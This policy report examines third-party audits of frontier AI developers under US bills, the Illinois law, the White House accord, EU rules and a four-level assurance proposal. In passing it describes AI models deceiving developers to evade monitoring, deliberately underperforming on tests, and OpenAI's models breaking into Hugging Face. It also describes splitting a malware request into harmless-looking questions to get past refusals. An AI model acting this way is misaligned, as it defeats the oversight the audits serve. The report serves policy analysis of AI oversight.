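But someone would have to decide what level of risk is acceptable. The bill's sponsors left detailed technical standards out of the text so that the standards could change with the technology. This is reasonable, but in the early years two verifiers might judge the same framework differently, and a developer would prefer the more lenient verifier. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, welcomes the bill but argues that oversight will begin too late unless developers keep records as events happen and the verification is truly independent. If nobody wrote down why managers approved a release in March, an auditor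 who arrives in December cannot easily reconstruct the reasons.

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also require developers to report critical safety incidents to the under secretary. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Breaking the reporting rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day, a far more serious penalty than the one in Illinois because it accrues daily.

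An older bill would go further on testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a plan for the Department of Energy to test advanced models and arrange independent third-party assessments "where feasible". Developers could not deploy a covered model without taking part, and those that did would owe at least $1 million a day. The department would run the tests and decide when to involve outsiders, so this is mainly a government testing program with some room for private assessors.

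The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, so even a bipartisan bill could face a veto.

### Would federal law replace the state audits?

Preemption, the federal override of state law, is one of the main attractions of a federal bill for the industry and one of the main obstacles to passing it. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft included a three-year clause restricting state laws. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors still want national rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan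 Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Peters praises the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to fifty different sets of state rules. States would keep some role, since their attorneys general could choose to receive developers' reports and to sue for penalties.

The public would probably gain if Congress replaced the Illinois audit with the FRONTIER Act's two checks. The federal compliance audit would cover much of what the Illinois audit covers, and the licensed verifier would add a judgement that no state requires. Overriding state law without imposing these duties would be much worse, because it would remove the country's only compulsory audit and leave the accord as the main source of outside checking.

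Trump has also tried to limit state AI regulation without Congress. In December 2025, he ordered federal agencies to identify state AI laws that conflict with his policy, challenge them in court and attach conditions to some federal funding. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, so the Illinois audit is still due to begin in 2028.

### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, who signed the accord for Anthropic, called it only "a start" at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November 2026, he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing of frontier models and place evaluators inside the companies. Under his proposal, the government could block a risky training run, and a developer that built a much stronger model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei does not support a general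 pause.

Evaluators who work inside a company could see things that a yearly auditor would miss, such as staff arguing about whether a test result was alarming. They could also examine a model while only employees had access to it. This early access matters more as developers use their models to speed up their own research, because a model can affect its successor long before any customer sees it. The waiting period would give outsiders time to find problems before the developer relied on the model. But evaluators who share an office with a company's engineers for a year may start to think like them, so an outside organization would need to employ the evaluators and move them between companies.

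Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic could pay for evaluators and withstand waiting periods more easily than a start-up could. But the same rules would delay Anthropic's own models, and a high threshold for coverage would exempt most small companies. Sacks's objection supports scrutinising who writes the standards and where the threshold is set more strongly than it supports rejecting outside evaluators altogether.

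### The accord beside the Illinois law

Under both the accord and the Illinois law, the company chooses its auditor, and neither assigns anyone to approve auditors. They differ most in what happens after the audit.

| Job | White House accord | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | The companies | Each developer, on topics that the law lists |
| Approving the checkers | Nobody | Nobody, though the law requires competence and bans financial interests |
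| Checking | An internal team and an auditor or evaluator that the company hires | An outside auditor that the developer hires every year |
| Publishing the results | No duty to publish | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days |
| Punishing failures | Nobody | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

The accord has some advantages. Its auditors should start a year before those in Illinois. They will examine whether controls work, while an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the developer did what it said it would do. The board committee is also a useful addition. Firms that win this work will gain experience before 2028, which should ease the shortage of qualified auditors that worried opponents of the Illinois law.

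A company could also give the accord legal force by writing the four layers into its published safety framework. State law would then penalise the company for breaking that framework. Whether a signatory does this would be a good test of how seriously it takes its promise, though the risk of a fine also gives its lawyers a reason to advise against it.

### The dispute over voluntary commitments

Trump defends the accord by arguing that the companies already police themselves well and that outsiders would struggle with such complex systems. He told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with misuse. His allies in Congress add that legislating takes too long. House Speaker Mike Johnson said advances in the technology had made the recommendations of an earlier House AI task force obsolete. Zuckerberg and Amodei both presented the accord as a beginning, and Sacks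 said on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The argument about speed has some force, since six rival companies accepted external auditors in one day, while Congress has failed for years to agree on a law. But complexity is a poor argument against compulsory audits, because the accord itself depends on an outsider being able to assess the controls. Prosecutors cannot do the auditors' job, because they usually act only after harm has occurred.

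Critics reply that companies under competitive pressure will not restrain themselves for long. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, called for strong legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers, which he said burdens the public. Companies were uneven in keeping their earlier White House commitments, made in 2023. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The administration also has political reasons to be lenient with the signatories. The Straits Times reports that some of the biggest personal donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political action committee that supports Trump, came from people who run or invest in AI companies, including $25 million from Brockman and his wife.

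Lawsuits may put some pressure on the companies even without a new law. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic has warned investors of unpredictable legal claims. A company that ignored its auditor's written warning would look bad in court after an accident. That risk also gives companies a reason to ask for narrow audits that are unlikely to produce such warnings. Rules on audit scope would therefore help even if every signatory meant well.

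Audit firms have asked for rules of this kind. Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, points out in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal* (2026) that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could help design a company's controls, accept a narrow scope and then issue a favourable report. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent review of assessors' work. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues in a Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), that without rules, careless auditors can undercut careful ones on price.

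Both firms would profit from the rules they propose. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and requiring accreditation would keep out some cheaper rivals, including small research groups that may understand the models better. The argument is still sound, and ACUS recommended similar safeguards for federal programmes long before anyone sold audits of frontier models. Desai concedes that technical evaluators and traditional assurance firms each lack some of the necessary skills.

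Even accredited auditors would face the problem of measurement. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes how hard it is to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Desai praises a new product from the American Institute of CPAs and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The product combines a standard examination of a firm's data controls with technical tests repeated every quarter. This approach is promising for businesses that sell AI agents, but the accord's auditors will also have to judge how a developer monitors a new model during training, before there is any product to certify.

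## The European Union: outside evaluators and platform audits

Two European Union laws already bring outsiders into some of the companies that signed the White House accord. A code of practice under the AI Act commits developers to having outside experts test their riskiest models. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. Platforms published full rounds of these audits in 2024 and 2025. The results help show how the Illinois audit might work, since there too a rich technology company will choose and pay its auditor.

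### When a developer must use outside evaluators

The AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the term covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

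The Act states these duties broadly, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must still comply with the Act in another way. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

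Under that chapter, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators assess its model for systemic risk. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the evaluators must have relevant technical expertise, academic or professional, and follow strict security and confidentiality rules, and the developer must give them adequate access. That access can include the model's written reasoning, the numbers it computes internally, and the version with the fewest safeguards. That version matters because a tester who sees only the public product may measure just how often the model refuses to help, and a thief who stole its weights could train those refusals away.

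A developer can skip the outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the Code, a judgement that depends partly on comparable benchmark scores, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The second is when it makes reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and fails.

The exception for similar models is sensible because a developer would otherwise pay to repeat the same tests after small updates. It should not apply to a developer whose new model is far more capable than its earlier ones, which is when outside testing matters most. The exception for a failed search is harder to enforce. Few organisations can do this work, and a good one may turn down a contract that allows it only a week. The developer could then truthfully say it had looked for an evaluator and found none, and a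 regulator would need to ask what terms it had offered to learn why.

The Code's outside checks are evaluations rather than audits, so the evaluators need not find out whether the developer followed its own safety framework.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories to the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rule on evaluators. Meta did not sign the Code, so it has made no promise under it to let outsiders test its models.

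### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could not enforce developers' duties during the first year after they took effect. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to request information and documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to fix problems or reduce risks, and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). These powers also cover companies that did not sign the Code, including Meta. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum penalty in Illinois.

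The Office used its new powers quickly. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests to model developers on August 24, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. But it has few people for the job. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget.

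The Office also depends heavily on what developers choose to disclose. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. He urged the Office to use its powers more actively, according to Gao (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

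According to the law firm Steptoe, the European Union's amendments to the AI Act entered into force on July 27, 2026, and delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, but did not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models. They also gave the AI Office more authority over AI systems, the products that developers build on models. The Office is now the only supervisor of most products whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of AI inside the very large platforms and search engines that the DSA covers.

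For these products, the amended EU text lets officials enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. American developers do most of their work elsewhere, so an inspection in Dublin might turn up little about how a company in San Francisco trains its models. The Office can also order a company to give access to its AI systems and explain them. It can appoint independent external auditors to help it monitor compliance, and they have much less reason to please the company because the regulator appoints them.

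The amendments go further for high-risk products that need an outside assessment before sale. The Commission is to assign the work to an approved assessor, and can withdraw it at once if the assessor does it badly. The company pays the assessor but does not choose it. This arrangement does not apply to the Code's evaluators.

### The yearly audit of large platforms

The DSA's audit duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU once the Commission has designated them. Under Article 37, each company must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether it complies with the law's rules on matters such as illegal content, advertising and the protection of children. The company must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which in the DSA include harm to fundamental rights, elections and public health.

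The independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. An audit firm may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. Its fee may not depend on the result, and it may not audit the same company under the DSA for more than ten years in a row. The ten-year limit will not force any company to change auditors until the 2030s, though a company can change at any time before then. As in Illinois, nobody licenses the auditors.

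The auditor gives one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. According to the text of the law in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the report must also describe the methods and main findings, declare the auditor's interests and, unless the opinion is positive, recommend specific measures and a timetable. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds detailed rules for conducting the audits. A positive opinion requires "reasonable" assurance, which accountants use to mean high but not absolute confidence.

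If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the company has a month to draw up a plan for carrying out the recommendations or to justify rejecting them. It publishes both the audit and this response. It may remove confidential material from the public version but must send the complete report to the Commission. Illinois, by contrast, lets developers redact the state's copy too.

### What the published audits found

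Three of the largest accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits, which the audited companies published in late 2024. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting. Only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second round a year later.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two rounds of audits. KPMG has an interest in their reputation, but its figures are the most complete available.

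| | Published in 2024 | Published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Opinions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look much worse than the detailed ones because a company can comply with dozens of obligations and still get a negative overall opinion for failing one. In the second round, the video site Stripchat received the only fully positive overall opinion, and Snapchat's was positive with comments. EY gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion because the Commission was investigating so many of their practices. Temu and XNXX had not published a report by December 2025.

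Auditors were most critical of duties they could check against records. In the second round, 43% of opinions were negative on the duty to tell people promptly what a platform had decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision. On the duty to reduce systemic risks, only 9% of opinions were negative, 30% were positive and 43% were positive with comments, while auditors declined to conclude in 17% of cases. KPMG attributes the many comments to the duty's broad and subjective wording.

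The improvement between the two rounds is hard to interpret. The percentages for single obligations leave out those on which auditors declined to conclude, so the average improves when an auditor reaches no conclusion instead of a negative one. The second round also included four new companies. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative opinion in the first round and had the highest share of them in the second. That change is probably exaggerated, because Wikipedia's auditor gave opinions on whole articles of the law and KPMG applied each opinion to every obligation in the article.

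### What the auditors would not judge

In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. The Commission was investigating both companies' compliance with those obligations, and the auditors argued that it might hold evidence they had not seen. Their industry group, the European Contact Group, had advised members to withhold conclusions in many such cases.

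Holznagel calls these gaps illegitimate in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. Article 37 has no exception for duties under investigation, and EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully with its requests. Any auditor might have missed something, so the possibility of unseen evidence is a reason to add a warning to an opinion rather than withhold it. Fear of legal liability is a more convincing explanation, since an auditor who clears a platform looks negligent if the Commission later fines it.

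Holznagel also found that auditors were reluctant to decide what the law requires. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, so its report mostly copied out the law and added the company's own definitions. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, and the penalty is a 24-hour block within the country concerned. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, but found no instance of EY questioning Facebook's definitions. The reports do at least make these internal thresholds public, so outsiders can now dispute them.

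The auditors did little testing of their own. EY's report describes inspecting a submission through Facebook's reporting tool and confirming that an automatic receipt went out. Holznagel suggests that auditors could send a platform many reports of illegal content and measure its response, as an evaluation of an earlier German law did. EY, KPMG and Deloitte declined to give any assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of platforms' algorithms, although these algorithms mainly choose what people see, which is a major source of the risks that the law covers.

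Auditors were inconsistent even on a narrow duty. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how they checked that eight platforms let influencers label paid posts. The auditors found all eight compliant, though they applied different levels of rigour and apparently interpreted the duty differently.

Some of these weaknesses may fade as the Commission sets clearer expectations. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* notes that auditors in the 2025–26 cycle can use new guidelines on protecting children and will check companies' commitments under a code of conduct on disinformation. Auditors would then have more than a company's own definitions to judge it against.

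### How X replaced its auditor

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over how it managed systemic risks. Against the industry group's advice, FTI judged X's compliance with its systemic risk duties. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on those duties.

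FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but never produced it. X also had a policy of leaving more borderline posts online while showing them to fewer people. It counted this only as a way of reducing risk, and FTI criticised it for not considering whether the policy might also create risk.

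X refused to carry out these recommendations. In its published response, it argued that the Commission was still investigating, that the meaning of the law was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the next audit, X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no conclusion on duties under investigation. According to KPMG, every opinion BDO gave on an individual obligation was positive or positive with comments. BDO still gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, but its audit no longer included FTI's specific criticisms, and it offered no evidence that X had fixed the problems.

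The Commission issued the first fine under the DSA on December 5, 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million for breaking transparency rules, including those on its advertising archive and verification badges. The Commission had been investigating these matters since 2023, before FTI's audit, and based the decision on its own findings. It had not yet ruled on X's management of systemic risks. In January 2026 it opened another investigation of X over Grok, the AI model from its sister company xAI, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

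The Commission may have learned something from FTI's report, but there is no public sign that it led to a penalty or made X change its conduct. Switching auditors would have been less useful to X if the rules had required the outgoing auditor to explain its departure to the regulator, or the new one to follow up its predecessor's findings.

### Do auditors go easy on the companies that pay them?

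The audits do not support the simplest version of this worry. Large accounting firms gave most of their clients a negative overall opinion two years in a row, and nearly all of those clients kept the same auditor. Companies can apparently tolerate negative findings about problems they can fix at modest cost, such as late notifications or missing data.

The firms were much more cautious about the open-ended duties, where a negative opinion would mean telling a client that its main product was dangerous. It is unclear how much the fees contributed to this, because the auditors' lack of agreed benchmarks and fear of being contradicted by the Commission also encouraged caution. FTI's report does not prove that other auditors were too lenient, since Holznagel points out that X may simply have complied less well than its rivals. Separating these explanations would require comparing auditors paid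 by the companies they audit with auditors paid by someone else, but the DSA provides only for the first.

The caution about open-ended duties is the more worrying result for frontier AI. Whether a developer's safeguards are adequate is an open-ended question, like whether a platform has reduced its risks to elections, and an auditor without firm standards will be tempted to check only that the paperwork exists.

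### ChatGPT's audit and catastrophic risk

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and designated Reddit and Roblox as platforms (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI must therefore pay for a yearly audit. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. The first platforms to be designated published their audits about 19 months later. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first audit would appear in spring 2028, around the time of the first Illinois audits.

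The public will learn little about catastrophic risk from the DSA audit. The audit covers a service that people in the EU already use, so an auditor could examine whether ChatGPT's search results mislead voters, but would have no clear reason to ask who can copy the model's weights or what an unreleased model does inside the company. The audit's methods would also be hard to apply to catastrophic risk. A platform makes millions of decisions about posts, and an auditor can learn a lot by checking a few hundred of them. Nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe by sampling past catastrophes, so an auditor of frontier AI has to judge how well safeguards would work against events that have not happened.

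The two laws overlap where AI is built into a very large platform or search engine. Under the 2026 amendments, the DSA's risk assessments and audits are the "first point of entry" for assessing such AI, though the AI Office can still investigate afterwards. But the amendments let officials use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If OpenAI's auditor found evidence that the company was neglecting its AI Act duties, the AI Office might have to ask OpenAI for permission to use it, or use its own powers to obtain the same evidence again.

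## A proposal for four levels of audit

Illinois and the White House accord both call for outside audits without specifying how thorough they should be. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale that would let the public tell a thorough audit from a shallow one. Its four AI Assurance Levels describe how much an auditor has checked directly and how much it has taken on trust. Brundage and colleagues also want rules to keep auditors independent, a programme to accredit them and a body to supervise them.

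### The institute behind the proposal

Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, spent seven years at OpenAI as a policy researcher and adviser before leaving in October 2024. He then co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US nonprofit that launched the day the paper came out. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI wants to develop audit standards and encourage their use, but not to become an audit firm. It plans some pilot audits, and Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the aim of these is to go "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100".

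AVERI had raised $7.5 million at its launch toward a goal of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors include the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. No donor gave a majority of the money. AVERI takes no cash from frontier developers but accepts free credits for testing their models, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Six developers had provided credits by late January.

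This rule is sensible, because few people would trust audit standards from an institute whose salaries were paid by the audited companies. But it does not separate AVERI from the industry completely. Current and former employees of frontier developers, though no executives, have donated to AVERI, and some of them may own shares in those companies. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), insures AI risks and writes standards that auditors could check, so it would gain from a market in audits. Two of its staff co-wrote the paper. These ties matter less for a think tank than for an auditor, since AVERI does not judge particular companies. They would matter more if AVERI began to rate auditors, and Brundage expects it to do some of an oversight body's work through informal pressure.

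### Why audit the whole company

Most outside assessments test a model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor can be right about the model but wrong about the company. They call this mistake an abstraction error and describe four ways to make it.

An auditor may look only at the best-behaved system. A developer runs many systems, including early versions for business partners, custom models for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled but miss an internal coding agent that can change the company's own software and has hardly any controls.

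Settings may also change after the audit. The same model becomes riskier if the developer loosens a filter, connects the model to a new tool or lets it remember more about its users. The auditor may have tested a configuration that the public never used.

Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A model may refuse to write malware but answer six harmless-looking questions whose answers add up to it. According to TBPN Digest, Brundage told an interviewer that attackers already split requests this way across several accounts, or even several companies' models. Assessing parts separately can also overstate the risk, because strong controls can keep a worrying model fairly safe.

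Finally, a company may have strong product security but protect its secrets badly. It might check every customer's identity and watch for abuse, yet keep its model weights on servers that hundreds of employees can reach. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the product's safeguards. At least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen.

To avoid these errors, an auditor would examine three things together: the models and the systems around them, the computing hardware, and the company's governance. If the auditor has records of how many chips the company has and what each group of them was used for last month, a large gap in those records could point to a model that nobody mentioned. Interviews about governance help the auditor judge how far to trust everything else. They might reveal, for example, that the people who wrote a safety report were under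 orders to finish it by launch day.

Besides misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, the proposed audits would also cover harms that arise from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. The California and New York laws leave these harms out.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls this the most expansive audit scope in the existing literature, but notes that nobody had proposed auditing whether a developer's staff understand what they are building. This omission matters more as AI systems do more of the research. An engineer could follow every procedure and approve AI-written code without being able to explain to an auditor how it works.

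### What auditors would do at each level

The table condenses the authors' descriptions. An API is the connection through which outside software sends requests to a model.

| | Level 1: limited | Level 2: moderate | Level 3: high | Level 4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months, at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access to models | Several versions through an API, with filters on or off, and the models' written reasoning | Partial access to models' internals, samples of training and test logs, removal of all safeguards | All models, training data and detailed logs | The same, with records that reveal tampering |
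| Access to the company | Organisation chart, written statements, a few key staff | Safety documents, decision records, staff from several departments | Any process, decision or relevant employee, and internal messages about safety | Full access for several independently chosen teams |
| Main methods | The auditor's own tests of dangerous capabilities, limited attacks on safeguards | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive attacks, checking that the audited model is the one in use | Automated monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks, surprise inspections, rewards for whistleblowers |
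| Can detect | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps in policy | Carelessness and selective reporting | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs |
| Cannot exclude | Any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | Sabotage of the monitoring, compromised chips | Entirely new methods of evasion |
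| Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

The biggest change comes at Level 3, where the auditor starts looking for fraud as well as mistakes and carelessness. At Levels 1 and 2, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them. The proposal recommends Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, for example those whose systems were within three months of the state of the art at some point in the past year. It acknowledges that a Level 1 engagement would not count as an audit under the standards of some other fields.

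A higher level means the auditor can be more confident in the audit's conclusion, not that the company is safer. A Level 4 auditor could be almost certain that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer states: "We ran our cyberattack test on the finished model with its safeguards off, and it completed 3 of 40 tasks."

At Level 1, the auditor would switch off the filters and give the model a private set of similar tasks. The claim would look plausible if the model completed few of them, but the developer would have to explain the result if it completed half. The auditor would still be relying on the developer's word that the test took place as described and that the model behind the API was the finished one.

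At Level 2, the auditor would rerun part of the developer's own test and read samples of the original logs. The auditor might find that staff had run the test five times with different settings and reported only the lowest score. The auditor would also look for signs that the model had deliberately underperformed, and would compare its statistical fingerprint with that of the model customers use. Release records and interviews would show whether managers had seen the result before approving the launch. A developer could still cheat by keeping a damaging run out of the logs.

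That sixth run would be much harder to hide at Level 3. The auditor would already have been monitoring the company during the test, and could compare the computing power the chips used with the work recorded in the logs. The auditor could also question any engineer involved and read the team's messages. If the developer trained the model further the next month, the monitoring would flag the change and the conclusion would lapse until somebody repeated the test. But the auditor would still be assuming that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

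At Level 4, the auditor would drop that assumption too. Separate teams would check the logs against cryptographic records, take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering, and visit data centres with little warning. An employee who knew of a secret test could earn a reward for reporting it. Level 4 is intended for uses such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China, in which each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

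Confirming that the test took place as described does not show that it was a good test. The 40 tasks might be too easy to indicate danger, or so artificial that a dangerous model would fail them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures and to check whether a test reflects how people would really use the model. An auditor hired only to verify the claim in the press release could give a useless test a clean report at any audit level.

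### Progress since January 2026

The proposal's target date for making Level 2 feasible has passed, and Level 3 could in theory follow within months. Much of the work published since January concerns individual parts of these audits.

In one pilot involving Google DeepMind, the benchmarking organisation MLCommons and AVERI, Google could not see the evaluator's prompts, so it could not train its models to pass them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Google DeepMind staff expect this guarantee to matter most in cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. The arrangement protects the auditor's secrets, but an audit at Level 2 or above also requires the company to reveal many of its own.

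Embedded assessors, whom Amodei also favours, could help with that. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. They would first examine how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models behave as intended. They would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. Brundage and colleagues had already suggested embedded auditors as a low-tech route to the continuous monitoring of Levels 3 and 4, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks and nuclear plants. Developers could adopt the approach quickly because it needs no new technology, but an embedded evaluator could still miss a project that only a few employees knew about.

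Level 4 depends on technology that is not ready. One promising tool is the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A developer could in principle use one to prove, without handing over the weights, that it had tested a particular model, but current versions need too much computing power to be practical at scale. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tested software for mutually confidential evaluations, but only on small models that no customer uses. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, describes a May 2026 meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these and other methods.

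The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes AVERI, has published a standard called AEF-1. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the results. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard" that would specify, for example, when auditors may see a company's training methods and whether they should use a company laptop to do so.

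AVERI endorsed the bill that became the Illinois audit law, but the law does not use the four levels. An audit there could fall between the first two levels, because the auditor must assess internal controls in detail, as at Level 2, but does not have to test a model. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that Illinois's emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. The agency could use it to recommend a minimum level without waiting for legislators to change the law.

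### Rules for the auditors

Many of the people best qualified to audit frontier developers own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclosed them. Public registers could list such ties. Audit firms would have to keep consulting separate from auditing and avoid depending heavily on any one client. Other professions often limit each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. Specialist AI auditors would find that limit hard to meet, since a firm with five equal clients would get 20% of its income from each.

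People who moved between a developer and an audit firm, in either direction, would face a cooling-off period. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, someone who had recently left a developer could do a narrow technical job under another person's supervision. The proposal acknowledges that a lead auditor might then act as a front for a conflicted subcontractor, which is one reason it calls for the lead auditor to sign the findings. Illinois requires the signature but has no cooling-off period.

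The paper argues that banning payments that depend on the result is not enough, because an auditor may still want next year's contract. At Level 3, it would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. It also calls for progress towards new payment models across the field by the end of 2026, but neither the White House accord nor the Illinois law provides for a new payment model.

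Brundage and colleagues find insurers especially promising among the possible payers, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. This incentive works well for ordinary losses, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, but less well for catastrophes, since an insurer pays only up to its policy limit and has little financial reason to care about damage beyond that. Brundage and colleagues themselves expect insurance to help mainly with the operational risks of using AI, rather than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. A levy on the industry or a fund run by a regulator would suit those development risks better.

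Each audit conclusion would also list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and would lapse if those conditions changed significantly. The auditor would review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, examine training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use software to watch for changes in the public product. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to cancel a conclusion. If every small update counted, conclusions would lapse within a week, but a higher threshold would let a developer alter its model step by step while keeping an old conclusion.

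Two smaller proposals would fix weaknesses in the Illinois law. Under the first, if a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst about what it withheld, and an independent body would settle disputes. Under the second, if a company published a summary of its audit, the auditor would have to confirm that the summary was fair.

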